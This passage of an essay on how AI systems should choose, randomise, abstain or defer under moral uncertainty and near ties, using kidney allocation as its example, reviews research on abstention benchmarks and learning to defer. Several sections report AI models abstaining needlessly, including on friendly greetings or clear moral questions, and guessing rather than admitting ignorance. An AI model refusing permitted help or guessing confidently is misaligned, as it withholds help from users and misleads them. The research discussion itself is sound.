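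Another test added a compromise, which was to divert the trolley towards two people. The agent could also push a large man in front of the trolley or do nothing. The utilitarian view favoured pushing the man whenever more than one person was on the main track, and the deontological view favoured doing nothing. Nash voting almost never chose the compromise, but variance voting chose it when the credences in the two views were similar.

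But variance voting had a different flaw. When Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" option that would harm a great many people, the agent never chose it, yet in many cases it switched from diverting the trolley to doing nothing. The doomsday option widened the spread of the utilitarian values, so rescaling shrank the utilitarian preference between the other two options. A user could therefore reverse a close decision by adding an absurd option.

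These experiments show how the rules behave when the moral values are given, but not whether an agent can work out those values for itself. The agents also could not delay or ask for advice.

Later work has extended the idea. *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (2023) combines models based on different ethical theories. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) lets people rank moral theories by priority, so that a higher theory always prevails. When two theories with the same rank conflict, the planner needs another procedure to choose.

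Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, argue that credences in moral theories should change with the situation. They imagine a firefighting robot in a hospital in a blockaded country. It can save either an unconscious patient in one room or a store of scarce insulin in another. The insulin matters most if the blockade lasts, which the robot can't predict well with its limited time and computing power. Szabo and Modgil would therefore lower the robot's credence in utilitarianism when it evaluates the insulin room but not the patient's room.

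Szabo and Modgil prove that using different credences for different options can lead an agent to choose an option that every view ranks lower. Suppose option A is worth 10 on one view and 2 on the other, while option B is worth 9 and 1. With credences of 10% and 90% for A, but 50% each for B, A scores 2.8 and B scores 5. They compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined, and think it isn't necessarily a fault. But an agent seems to have little reason to accept such a result when the unreliable part of its reasoning is a forecast rather than a moral view. The robot could treat the length of the blockade as missing information and average over the possibilities, using the same credences for both rooms. It would then never choose a room that both views ranked lower, though its estimate of the blockade's length might still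 be poor.

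## Choosing anyway by picking, lottery or commitment

The rules for moral uncertainty often permit giving the kidney to either patient, and an indifferent chooser has no reason to favour one over the other, but someone still has to receive it. On one view, a tie is therefore no reason to avoid choosing, because a chooser can have an excellent reason to take one of two options without a reason to prefer either.

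### Picking

Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser named this kind of selection "picking" in "Picking and Choosing", an essay in Social Research's *Rationality, Choice, and Morality* (1977). People choose when they take something because they prefer it, and pick when they are indifferent between the options but take one anyway. The essay's standard example is a supermarket shopper facing a row of identical soup tins, who has a reason to take a tin but no reason to take any particular one.

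A shopper who refused to take a tin without a reason to prefer it would end up with no soup. Similarly, if a transplant for either patient is worth 100 points and the patients are exactly tied, the assistant gains 100 points by naming either one and nothing by naming neither if the kidney then goes to waste. Picking can't be a mistake, since neither patient is the better choice. But refusing loses very little if a ranked list would send the kidney to a suitable patient anyway.

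According to *The Concept of Picking* (Stone, 2011), when reasons fail to single out an option, the agent falls back on a causal process unrelated to reasons. The shopper might take the nearest tin, and firms do pay for conspicuous shelf space. The assistant might habitually name the first patient in the list, which is an ordinary way to pick when the tie is real.

Stone distinguishes picking from acting on a hunch and from holding a formal lottery, and concludes that picking and choosing need different kinds of justification. To justify choosing Alvarez, the assistant has to point to something about him, but to justify picking him, it has to show that nothing about either patient gives a reason to prefer one over the other. Before picking, it should therefore rule out any option that another clearly beats. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein points out in *Cass Sunstein: Picking vs. Choosing*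 that picking then has the advantage of being easier and simpler than choosing. He thinks even government officials should sometimes pick.

### Picking between incomparable options

Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser wrote about cases of indifference. If Alvarez and Brandt are incomparable, refusing to pick still wastes the kidney, but picking is harder to defend.

In hard cases, according to *Choosing, Picking, and Reason to Choose*, there are reasons for each option and weighing them doesn't settle the choice, yet picking arbitrarily seems wrong. Wang thinks how wrong it seems depends on what is at stake. Picking seems entirely appropriate between a holiday in Lisbon and one in Barcelona, even if the two are incomparable, but a coin toss seems unfitting for Sartre's student, who must choose between going to war and staying with his mother.

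A series of picks can also add up to a loss. Hare's *Take the sugar* (2010) describes the pattern that the small-improvement test looks for, in which the chooser prefers a slightly improved A, called A+, to A, but has no preference between B and either version. Suppose a hospital has this attitude to our two patients, and each reassignment of the kidney adds three hours in cold storage.

1. The hospital assigns the kidney to Alvarez, who would get it fresh (A+).
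2. It reassigns the kidney to Brandt (B). Neither A+ nor B is better, so the switch is permissible.
3. It reassigns the kidney to Alvarez, who now gets it after six more hours in storage (A). Neither B nor A is better, so this switch is permissible too.

Alvarez ends up with a worse kidney than the one the hospital took away from him. A hospital that ranked A+ and B exactly equal would have refused the second switch, because A is worse than A+ and would therefore also rank below B. Some decision theorists conclude that gaps in a ranking are irrational. The more practical worry is that an assistant that picks afresh each time someone asks could lead a hospital through these same steps.

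An agent can avoid this by never taking an option worse than one it has already turned down. By step 3 the hospital has turned down A+, so it rules out A and the kidney stays with Brandt. That outcome is no worse than the starting point. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences: A Formal Statement* gives a formal argument that agents with incomplete preferences need not be exploitable in this way.

The remedy has drawbacks. It requires a record of earlier assignments, and it changes how the agent behaves. The hospital started with no preference between Brandt and Alvarez with the older kidney, but after the first switch it acts as if it preferred Brandt. Over many choices, an agent's own history might fill in its ranking until no gaps remained, an effect known as trammelling. One commenter on the formal statement objected that its proposal merely moves all the trammelling to the beginning. This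 hardly matters for one kidney, but it matters more to researchers who want an AI to keep certain gaps on purpose, for instance so that it has no preference about whether people shut it down.

### The two closed boxes

Caspar Hare also devised a case, known as opaque sweetening, that combines incomparability with chance. Someone tosses a fair coin to decide which of two closed boxes gets a ski holiday voucher and which gets a beach holiday voucher, then adds $20 to the larger box.

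| Box | If the coin landed heads | If it landed tails |
|---|---|---|
| Larger | Ski holiday and $20 | Beach holiday and $20 |
| Regular | Beach holiday | Ski holiday |

The chooser has no preference between a ski holiday and a beach holiday, and adding $20 to either isn't enough to create one. A coin toss decides which holiday goes in which of two boxes, and the larger box also contains $20. It seems she must take the larger box, because both boxes offer an even chance of each holiday and the larger one adds $20. But however the coin landed, the larger box contains one holiday plus $20 and the other box contains the other holiday, and she has no preference between those. She knows before opening either box that she won't prefer the contents of the larger one, so it would be odd if rationality required her to take it.

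Doody's *Hard Choices Made Harder* shows how deep the conflict is by setting out four principles that cannot all be true. Suppose first that nobody had added the $20.

- Neutrality: the two boxes then offer the same prizes with the same chances, so she should be indifferent between them.
- Strict dominance: the larger box with $20 is better than the larger box without it, however the coin landed, so she should prefer it.
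- Sensitivity to sweetening: if she prefers one option to a second and is indifferent between the second and a third, she should prefer the first to the third. So she should prefer the larger box with $20 to the regular box.
- Never worse: if she would not prefer the larger box's prize however the coin landed, nothing requires her to prefer the larger box.

Hare cautiously sides with Neutrality, because anything the chooser can say for the regular box she can also say for the larger one, which has $20 in it. Miriam Schoenfield defends a principle like the fourth, on the grounds that requiring people to take the larger box goes beyond what they care about, which is actually getting something of value. Doody finds that the best argument for either principle is also an argument against the other. On Hare's view, only the possible prizes and their chances matter, while on Schoenfield's it also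 matters what the other box holds in each case.

The case for the larger box looks stronger to me when the same chooser faces the problem repeatedly, as an AI system often would. Over 1,000 independent rounds, always taking the larger box would win roughly 500 of each holiday and $20,000, while always taking the regular box would win roughly 500 of each and no money. On average, the two totals would differ by only about 25 holidays of each kind, so the chooser would gain about $800 for each holiday that differs. Someone who wouldn't give up the beach for $20 might well give it up for $800. Similarly, if two ways of breaking ties give patients the same chances, a transplant service should use the one that leaves kidneys in storage for less time.

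### Settling the choice by commitment

Ruth Chang thinks that when options are on a par, people can commit themselves to one instead of picking, and the commitment gives them a reason for it that they didn't have before. Sartre's student might commit himself to caring for his mother and so become someone for whom her needs outweigh the war, without learning anything new about either option. This differs from a coin toss mostly because a commitment should also shape his later choices.

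Wang agrees that people can do this but doubts that AI agents can, and calls this difficulty the Resolution Problem. For Wang, resolving a hard choice means going from no preference to a preference through deliberation, without new information. Using a random number or fixed weights would produce a name but leave the choice as hard as before. People resolve such choices by changing what they want, and Wang knows of no technology that lets an AI change its objectives in a comparable way. Some systems do adjust their own reward models, but within learning rules that people designed for human purposes.

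It's also unclear whether anyone should want an AI to do this. An agent that revises its own objectives could drift away from human ones, and its decisions would be even harder to interpret. Perhaps some trade-offs between values should belong to people in any case. Wang's main reason in favour is accountability. Randomising cuts the causal link between an agent's internal states and its choice, which partly releases the agent from responsibility. So if people ever want to hold an AI accountable for a hard choice, the AI will have to resolve it rather than randomise. Wang admits that this is a big "if" and gives no overall verdict.

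The accountability argument seems weak for a hospital, because there are people to hold accountable for how the system breaks ties. The hospital can also make the commitment itself. Its ethics committee could deliberate, decide to settle close cases by waiting time, publish the policy and have the assistant apply it. The same reason would then apply to later patients, and no AI would have to rewrite its objectives. This would also prevent a model that serves hundreds of hospitals from making one commitment for all of them.

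### Lotteries and fixed rules

With holidays, it hardly matters how someone picks. When the options are people, each of them has a stake in the method.

The philosopher John Taurek argued in 1977 that someone who could save either one person or five others might reasonably flip a coin, since that would give all six an equal chance. Many philosophers think the numbers should count, but tossing a coin to choose between two people is much less controversial. John Broome's theory offers an explanation, which is that fairness requires satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength. Two equal claims to one kidney can't both be satisfied, but a lottery can give each claimant an equal chance, which is a partial substitute. Broome extends this to nearly equal claims, where the unfairness of passing someone over may outweigh a slightly better result. This may be why some people in the study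 by McElfresh and colleagues preferred a coin flip to deciding by a difference of one drink a week.

Lotteries also spare people an unpleasant judgment. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher, 2022) gives the example of three sailors on a raft that can carry only two. Drawing lots lets them decide quickly without anyone judging whose life is worth more.

The usual alternative is a fixed rule, like the US practice of putting the patient who registered earlier first. A fixed rule is easy to check afterwards, whereas someone who dislikes the result of a private coin toss can quietly toss again. How fair the rule is depends on what it ranks people by. Registration date is related to how long patients have waited, though it may favour those whose doctors refer them promptly. Alphabetical order would always put Alvarez ahead of Brandt for no relevant reason.

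If a hospital wants a lottery, the assistant should run a random-number program once and record the result, rather than try to pick a name at random itself. A name that a language model produces "at random" may follow the order of the list, and models rarely choose a coin flip when offered one.

### One habit and 1,000 applicants

A single arbitrary pick may do no harm, but an AI system can repeat the same pick across a whole industry. The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman, writing about hiring and lending, argue that an isolated arbitrary decision usually wrongs nobody. By "arbitrary" they mean that the decision serves the decider's own aims poorly, and an employer doesn't owe it to applicants to pursue its own interests well. But when many employers make the same arbitrary decision, the same people lose one opportunity after another. Exclusion on that scale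 needs a justification, which an arbitrary rule can't provide.

Suppose 1,000 equally qualified people apply to the same 20 employers, each of which can interview 100 of them. Every employer uses the same assistant, which breaks ties by taking the first names listed. Who gets interviewed depends entirely on how the employers order their lists.

| Order of the list | Applicants with no interview anywhere | Chance that the last person in the alphabet gets at least one |
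|---|---|---|
| Alphabetical | 900 | 0% |
| One random order, shared by all 20 employers | 900 | 10% |
| A new random order for each employer | About 122 | 88% |

In every row the employers hold 2,000 interviews and see equally good candidates, so they lose nothing by spreading the opportunities. The shared random order gives everyone an equal chance, as Broome's theory requires, but it shuts out as many people as alphabetical order does. Only separate draws solve the problem that worries Creel and Hellman. Under alphabetical order, the 900 may also not be a random group, because surnames vary with ethnic background.

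Buying from different vendors might not help much. Creel and Hellman expect that systems trained on the same data will often reject the same people. They recommend keeping several models that perform about equally well and choosing one at random for each decision, so that a person one model wrongly rejects still has a chance with another.

With 1,000 tied applicants and 100 places, every selection method gives identical applicants different results, so the principle that like cases should be treated alike doesn't count against lotteries in particular. A lottery at least gives all the applicants the same chance, while the alphabetical rule selects by an irrelevant difference, even though it does so consistently. Creel and Hellman add that people are alike or unalike only relative to some purpose. In their view, the complaint that a selection rule treats similar applicants differently usually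 means that the rule serves its purpose badly.

Accountability is a more serious concern. Explanations let rejected applicants correct errors in their records and make discrimination harder to hide, but telling applicants only that they lost a lottery does neither. The employer can answer much of this objection by also telling them which criteria put them in the tie, since chance decided only the last step.

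The claim that one arbitrary decision wrongs nobody doesn't carry over easily to kidney allocation. A transplant service, unlike a private employer, has duties to all its patients. It also publishes its criteria, and Creel and Hellman accept that announcing criteria can entitle people to have them followed. So it should pick arbitrarily, even once, only among patients whom its criteria leave tied.

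### Relief from tragic choices

Danaher sees a benefit in handing some of these decisions to machines. Danaher calls a choice tragic when moral obligations or values conflict and no decision can reconcile them, so that even a sensible decision leaves a moral stain. People cope by persuading themselves that the choice wasn't tragic, by passing it to someone else, or by making it and living with the consequences. Passing it on concentrates the distress in a few people, such as the content moderators who view disturbing material so that others don't have to. Danaher assumes that present-day machines feel no such distress, so handing tragic choices to them causes less of it.

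This works only if people accept what Danaher calls a responsibility gap, in which the machine cannot be responsible for the outcome and nobody tries to trace responsibility back to a person. Most writers on AI want to close such gaps, but Danaher would leave some open, only for tragic choices and only when the system is reliable and takes account of the conflicting values. People who handed over too many choices might also lose the ability to make them.

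The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci denies that delegation shifts the burden. He thinks hospital managers who let a machine allocate resources remain as responsible for the result as if they had decided it themselves. Danaher replies that a decision to delegate can be blameless even when the choice itself could not be, and that people shouldn't bear much blame for tragic choices anyway. This reply is plausible when each option was defensible, but it wouldn't excuse managers whose system had overlooked a failed cross-match.

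Others worry about "agency laundering", in which people use a machine to obscure their own part in a harm. Rubel and colleagues accuse Facebook of this for blaming a complex algorithm when its advertising system facilitated antisemitic ads. As a safeguard, Danaher proposes that people deliberate openly before delegating a choice, including about whether it is really tragic, and that insurance funds compensate people for unexpected harm. The law scholar Rebecca Crootof reviewed Danaher's paper warmly for Jotwell but expects to keep arguing, with more nuance, for closing accountability gaps.

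A lottery might offer the same relief with no AI involved. Danaher answers that many tragic choices call for some weighing of values, such as how to divide a budget among hospitals. That's fair, but it doesn't answer the objection for two patients who are close to tied. A lottery would relieve the coordinator just as well as an AI would, and its result wouldn't look like a judgment of either patient.

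A coordinator whose assistant gives her only the name "Alvarez" may feel relieved because she believes it found the right answer. Danaher ranks this kind of self-persuasion as the least attractive way to cope.

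## Abstaining when there may be no right answer

Most research on abstention belongs to selective prediction, the study of systems that answer or decline each case according to their confidence. It usually deals with classification, such as medical diagnosis, where each case has one correct label. The field's basic rule needs changing before it suits a choice between two patients who are nearly tied.

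### Chow's rule

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, name C. K. Chow's papers of 1957 and 1970 among the earliest studies of the subject. In the simplest version of Chow's rule, a correct answer costs nothing, an error costs 1 and abstaining costs c. If the system's best answer has a probability p of being correct, answering costs 1 − p on average. The system should abstain when that is more than c, which means when

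p < 1 − c

Suppose the assistant has to predict whether Brandt's cross-match will come back positive. A wrong answer has a loss of 1, and abstaining has a loss of 0.2 because a technician must then rush the test. The threshold for answering is therefore 80% confidence. At 90% confidence, answering has an expected loss of 0.1, so the assistant should answer. At 70%, the expected loss is 0.3, so it should abstain. On a yes-or-no question, the more likely answer always has a probability of at least 50%, so the assistant should never abstain if the loss from abstaining is more than 0.5.

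*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* shows that the rule stops giving the best trade-off when the confidence figures contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. An assistant that was overconfident only about negative cross-matches could then have a stricter threshold for those.

### Coverage and selective risk

El-Yaniv and Wiener use two numbers to describe a system that can abstain. Coverage is the share of cases it answers. Selective risk is its average loss on those cases. If every error counts as 1, this is the error rate among its answers.

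Suppose a system faces 100 cases. It is 95% confident in 50 of them, 85% confident in 30 and 60% confident in 20, and these figures are accurate. The table shows the results at different confidence thresholds.

| Policy | Coverage | Expected errors | Selective risk | Total cost if abstaining costs 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 100% | 15 | 15% | 15 |
| Answer at 80% confidence or more | 80% | 7 | 8.75% | 11 |
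| Answer at 90% confidence or more | 50% | 2.5 | 5% | 12.5 |
| Answer nothing | 0% | 0 | undefined | 20 |

Chow's threshold of 80% gives the lowest total loss. Plotting risk against coverage for every threshold gives the risk–coverage curve. An organisation can choose its point on the curve by assigning a loss to abstention, as Chow did, or by setting a limit on selective risk and choosing the highest coverage within that limit. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) discusses both approaches. With a limit of 5%, the system in the table would answer only 50 cases.

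The curve runs from a system that answers everything to one that never makes an error. El-Yaniv and Wiener study the error-free end for noise-free problems, in which one rule from a known set classifies every case correctly. A system can avoid all errors on these problems by answering only when every rule that fits its training examples gives the same answer. If the set of rules is finite, the system will very likely answer nearly all cases once it has enough examples, but with an infinite set, an unfavourable mix of cases can force it to abstain on everything.

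This strategy resembles Wang's ensemble, which prefers an option only when all its reward models do. But in El-Yaniv and Wiener's setting, one rule is the true one, and more examples help to identify it. When two patients are incomparable, several ways of weighing waiting time against benefit are permissible and none is the true one, so more examples may not make the reward models agree.

### From errors to losses

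Chow's rule assumes that a correct answer exists and that every error costs the same. Value choices can break both assumptions.

Suppose two options are worth 10.0 and 9.9, but the assistant can't tell which is which. Its confidence is 50%, so with an abstention cost of 0.2 it would abstain under Chow's rule. But choosing the worse option would lose only 0.1, so the average loss from choosing is 0.05. That is less than the loss of 0.2 from abstaining, so the assistant should choose. If the options were worth 10 and 0 instead, its confidence would still be 50% but the average loss from choosing would be 5, so it should abstain, provided that the loss from abstaining is still only 0.2.

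The rule works for both cases if expected loss replaces the probability of error. An option's loss is the value of the best option minus its own value, and its expected loss is the average over everything the assistant thinks might be true. The assistant should find the option with the smallest expected loss and abstain only if that loss is greater than the cost of abstaining. When there are two options and a wrong choice loses L whichever way it goes, the assistant should abstain when

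p < 1 − c / L

| Loss from a wrong choice | Abstain if confidence is below (c = 0.2) |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | never abstain |
| 0.4 | 50%, so never with two options |
| 1 | 80% |
| 10 | 98% |

Chow's rule is the row where the loss is 1.

Unequal losses can also change which option the assistant should take. Suppose it is 70% confident that Brandt is the right recipient. Wrongly passing over Alvarez would lose 10 points, while wrongly passing over Brandt would lose 2. The expected loss is 0.3 × 10 = 3 points for naming Brandt and 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 points for naming Alvarez. If the assistant has to name someone, it should name Alvarez, even though Brandt is more likely to be the right recipient.

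Whether a correct answer exists depends on the kind of tie. Under moral uncertainty, a correct answer exists, and the expected loss from choosing now equals the expected gain from learning which moral view is correct. If the patients are exactly equal, nothing is lost by choosing either one, so abstaining isn't justified if it has any downside.

If the patients are incomparable, "the probability that Alvarez is the right choice" has no meaning, so the assistant can't calculate an expected loss. It can still calculate the most that each choice could lose under any permissible weighting. In the example of Wang's ensemble, one weighting put Alvarez a point ahead and the other put Brandt a point ahead, so neither choice could lose more than 1 point. A low maximum is a good reason to choose, but when the maximum is high, the decision depends on how much weight to give the worst case, which is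 a further value judgment.

### Missing evidence and balanced cases

An assistant may abstain because it lacks evidence or because the case is balanced, and more information reliably helps only with the first. *AbstentionBench* makes a similar distinction among its six reasons to abstain. A question with "underspecified context" could be answered if someone supplied the missing details, such as a cross-match absent from a patient's record. If a question has "underspecified intent", the user can clarify their aim. An "answer unknown" question would stay unanswerable however many details the user added. "Subjective" questions depend on personal viewpoint or experience. The other two reasons are false premises and stale information.

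The assistant can often tell the two situations apart by imagining how the missing fact might turn out. If any result would end the doubt, as with Brandt's cross-match, the assistant should ask for it. If every plausible result would leave the patients about equal, asking for more records only adds delay. Moral uncertainty falls between the two, because another blood test won't reduce it but reflection or good advice might.

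Low confidence is a poor guide to which situation the assistant is in. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) shows that raising the confidence threshold for abstaining avoids lowering accuracy only if the decisions it removes are, on average, no more accurate than those it keeps. In tests on film recommendations, online shopping and clinical triage, this condition nearly always held when the uncertainty came from sparse data. It held much less well when film ratings had shifted over time. A confidence score based on the number of past ratings then did no better than abstaining at random, because even plentiful old ratings reflected tastes that had since changed.

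A near tie is different from uncertainty about the facts, so a score that measures only confidence in the facts would not flag one between two patients whose records are complete.

### What current models do

*AbstentionBench* tested 20 models from 2024 and 2025 on 20 sets of questions. The main measure was recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which a model abstained. Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of unknowable questions to nearly zero on medical questions with the patient's details removed. Larger models did no better than smaller ones.

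Training for reasoning made two models worse at abstaining. Average recall fell from 66% in the original model to 46% in the reasoning version for one pair, and from 71% to 43% for the other, while accuracy on answerable questions rose slightly. The reasoning models often expressed doubt in their reasoning and then gave a definite answer. The drop may not be inevitable, since OpenAI's o1, also a reasoning model, had a recall of 66%, close to GPT-4o's 69%.

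The results on subjective questions are harder to interpret. The benchmark counted Llama 3.1 8B as abstaining on 73% of them, but the AI judge was told to count a balanced statement of several perspectives as an abstention. Such a reply might still point the coordinator towards Alvarez. The judge was also told whether the model should have abstained, which could have biased its verdicts, although they agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

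The benchmark also counts abstention as the correct response to every ambiguous dilemma it takes from MoralChoice. That is doubtful under the expected-loss version of the rule, because some of them are about matters such as white lies, where either choice may do little harm and a person who asks for advice may reasonably want some.

Newer models show a similar pattern. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested whether models that could direct robots abstain when they should, using 6,069 pairs of images and instructions. Six models abstained on 9.2% to 39.0% of the pairs. Within the GPT 5.4 family, more reasoning effort lowered the rate and model size made little difference. The models abstained on 41.3% of instructions that referred to a missing object but only 2.6% of those with an ambiguous reference. Choosing despite an ambiguous reference isn't always a mistake. A robot told to "bring me the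 cup" can reasonably pick either of two identical cups, but not if they hold different medicines.

*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether abstention depends on the question at all. Eight models answered 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic research, each with the option "I abstain from answering". One version included the correct answer, and the other replaced it with a wrong one.

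| Model | Abstains, correct answer listed | Abstains, correct answer removed |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5% | 51.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 0.0% | 1.5% |

Across eight models, removing the correct answer raised abstention by only 5.05 points on average, and the rise was statistically significant only for Astra and Fable 5.1. How often a model abstained depended far more on its general readiness to abstain than on whether a correct answer was available.

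Wilcox and colleagues call it "false abstention" when a model abstains although the correct answer is listed, but a model that doesn't know the answer may be right to abstain. The two models that almost never abstained when the correct answer was listed chose it only about 50% to 60% of the time. Under Chow's rule, with a penalty of 0.2 for abstaining, they would have declined many of those questions. No Arctic scientist checked the questions, so some of the answers marked correct may be wrong.

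### How scoring can train guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models guess partly because the usual tests reward it. Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A model that guesses a stranger's birthday has about a 1 in 365 chance of scoring a point, while one that admits ignorance has none. Under this scoring, abstaining is never the best strategy, however unsure the model is. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit at most. Training models to do well on such tests therefore tends to produce models that guess.

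The argument about scores is sound, but it doesn't show how much of the guessing comes from scoring. *AbstentionBench* followed one family of models through successive stages of training and found that the last stage, which rewarded verifiably correct answers, reduced average abstention recall slightly, from 53% to 51% in the smaller model and from 67% to 66% in the larger. Astra abstained on 63% of the Arctic questions, so a developer can produce a model that abstains often while these tests remain in use.

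Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a stated target t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each error. A correct answer scores 1 and "I don't know" scores 0. If an answer has probability p of being correct, the expected score for giving it is p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is positive only when p is greater than t. With a target of 80%, an error loses 4 points. This is Chow's rule with an abstention penalty of 0.2, because abstaining scores 1 point less than a correct answer, while an error scores 5 points less.

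Penalizing all errors equally suits questions of fact better than near ties. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their approach ignores the size of errors. A model trained this way on value choices could learn to abstain between options worth 10.0 and 9.9, even though abstaining does more harm than picking the slightly worse one. Where people agree on what the options are worth, a test could deduct points for the value each choice loses and apply a realistic penalty for each abstention. Where people disagree, the test has no correct answer to grade against, and marking every departure from the majority view as an error would train the model to hide close calls.

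### Training, thresholds and guarantees

Research suggests that it is easy to get a model to abstain more. *AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, 2026) studied reasoning models that notice a missing fact, invent a value for it and answer anyway. Qwen3-4B did this in more than two-fifths of the cases where its reasoning had identified the gap. Li and Gu trained it on a single problem about the cost of a payphone call, with the initial rate left out. They trained the model to match a copy of itself that had a two-sentence instruction to answer if the question was answerable and otherwise abstain.

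After ten training steps, correct abstention on unanswerable questions, including ones about history and graduate-level science, rose from 47.0% to 86.1%. False abstention rose from 0% to 3.2%, and accuracy on answerable questions fell from 90.6% to 87.1%. Giving the untrained model the two-sentence instruction had raised correct abstention to 74.8% without any training. Training on the same payphone problem with the rate restored brought no gain. The method therefore teaches a model to abstain when information is missing, and the model may not abstain when a case is balanced but the records are complete.

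More forceful methods can make a model abstain where it has no reason to. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that shifting a model's internal activity in a direction associated with abstention raised abstention to 88–98% on subjective questions, ambiguous questions and questions about changing facts. It also raised abstention on friendly conversational openers from 8–14% to 64–90%. For example, Llama's reply to "Hey man, what's up?" was that there was no prior conversation or context.

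Another approach leaves the model unchanged and adds a separate confidence check that withholds doubtful answers. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares this with training models to abstain, and notes that such comparisons are misleading unless the systems answer the same share of questions. A model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right gives fewer wrong answers than one that answers 80% and gets 90% right, but the second might do just as well if it answered only the 5% it was most confident about.

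Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained three small open models purely for accuracy on trivia-style questions, then added a confidence check. When answering the same share of questions, these models had error rates on average 1.5 to 9.4 percentage points lower than those of three methods that train abstention into the model. Their confidence threshold also stayed adjustable. But retraining one of the rival methods with different rewards for abstaining changed the share of questions it answered by less than 5 percentage points in eight of nine settings. An adjustable threshold matters for value choices because the right threshold depends on the stakes. If abstaining loses 0.2, the same assistant might need to answer at 50% confidence when a mistake loses 0.1 and abstain at 97% confidence when a mistake loses 10.

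A confidence check can also come with a statistical guarantee. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, run the model on questions with known answers and count the errors among the answers that each confidence threshold would let through. They add a safety margin for chance to each count and pick the most permissive threshold whose total stays below a chosen limit.

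One version of the margin is √(ln(1/δ) / 2n), where n is the number of answers let through and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. Suppose the limit is 10%, δ is 5% and there is only one threshold to check. If 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong, the error rate is 5%, the margin is 3.9% and the threshold passes. If 5 of 100 are wrong, the error rate is still 5%, but the margin is 12.2% and the threshold fails. Checking several thresholds requires a wider margin for each.

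The guarantee holds only if future questions resemble the test questions and every test question has a reference answer. A hospital has no reference answers for incomparable patients. It could use its ethics committee's past verdicts, but the guarantee would then cover only how often the assistant disagrees with the committee. If the committee had tossed coins in close cases, some of those disagreements would be meaningless.

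### What abstaining costs

So far, abstaining has had a fixed loss of 0.2, but in practice the loss depends on what happens next. Doku notes that when a ranking system abstains, it often falls back on a default such as listing the most popular items. Suppose the hospital's default is its ranked list, the patient at the top is the right one half the time, and naming the wrong one loses 10 points. Abstaining then has an expected loss of 5 points plus any loss from delay, so it is no better than choosing at random. A fixed loss of 0.2 would be realistic only if the list, or whoever decided next, was almost always right. An assistant that doesn't know the default can't tell whether abstaining is the cautious option.

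Abstention can also become a way to avoid hard questions. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) found that models given the chance to abstain did so readily on moral reasoning questions, even though they answered these more accurately than mathematics and science questions. This withholds help from people facing difficult decisions, though it may be sensible modesty about a contested subject. An assistant that never takes a position on a moral question avoids criticism, but the coordinator still has to choose a patient. If an assistant often abstained even on clear moral cases, that would suggest it was avoiding the subject rather than detecting ties.

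Users may also learn to trigger abstention. Suppose Brandt is at the top of the hospital's list and the assistant would narrowly favour Alvarez. A doctor who wants Brandt to get the kidney only has to make the case look balanced, not persuade the assistant that Brandt has the better claim. If the doctor adds that "several colleagues see this differently", for example, the assistant may abstain, and the kidney will then go to Brandt under the hospital's list.

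Some evidence suggests that presentation alone can have this kind of effect. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), the small model Gemma 2 9B abstained on 99.2% of one set of yes-or-no questions when the prompt stated a person's demographic identity, but on only 3.4% when an easy puzzle disguised it. Most of the newer models almost never abstained in either condition, so they gave a user little to exploit in this way. Training them to abstain more could make them easier to exploit. The study didn't test deliberate manipulation, but the persuasive lines that van Nuenen and Sachdeva added to everyday dilemmas changed about a tenth of verdicts.

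A hospital can make the trick harder by having the assistant judge closeness from the patients' records alone, without the doctor's commentary. When the assistant abstains, the hospital can also hold a lottery among the tied patients instead of using the usual list. The doctor could then get Brandt at most an even chance, but that is still better than Brandt's chance if the assistant had named Alvarez, so the hospital should also check whether the assistant abstains unusually often in some doctors' cases.

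## When handing the choice to a person improves it

An assistant that abstains leaves the outcome to whatever happens next. One that defers picks what happens next, so it can compare its own likely performance with that of the person it would ask. The basic rule is to defer when

AI's expected loss > person's expected loss + cost of asking

In the high-stakes kidney tie, the expected loss is 5 points if the assistant chooses and 2.5 if a committee that is right 75% of the time chooses. If the delay adds a loss of 1 point, deferring loses 3.5 in total, so the assistant should defer. In the low-stakes tie, the same committee would save only 0.025 points, far less than the delay would lose.

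Chow's rule for abstention applies a fixed penalty for not answering. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, proposed "learning to defer" as a more general approach and proved that a fixed penalty is the special case in which the person does equally well on every case. In their example, a model that detects melanoma is very inaccurate on the non-pigmented kind. If the doctor is even less accurate on that kind, the model should still make the diagnosis, so low confidence alone does not justify deferring.

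### How a system learns when to defer

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derived a simple rule for cases where all errors are equally bad and asking a person has no downside. The system should defer if the person is at least as likely to be right on this case as the model's best answer is.

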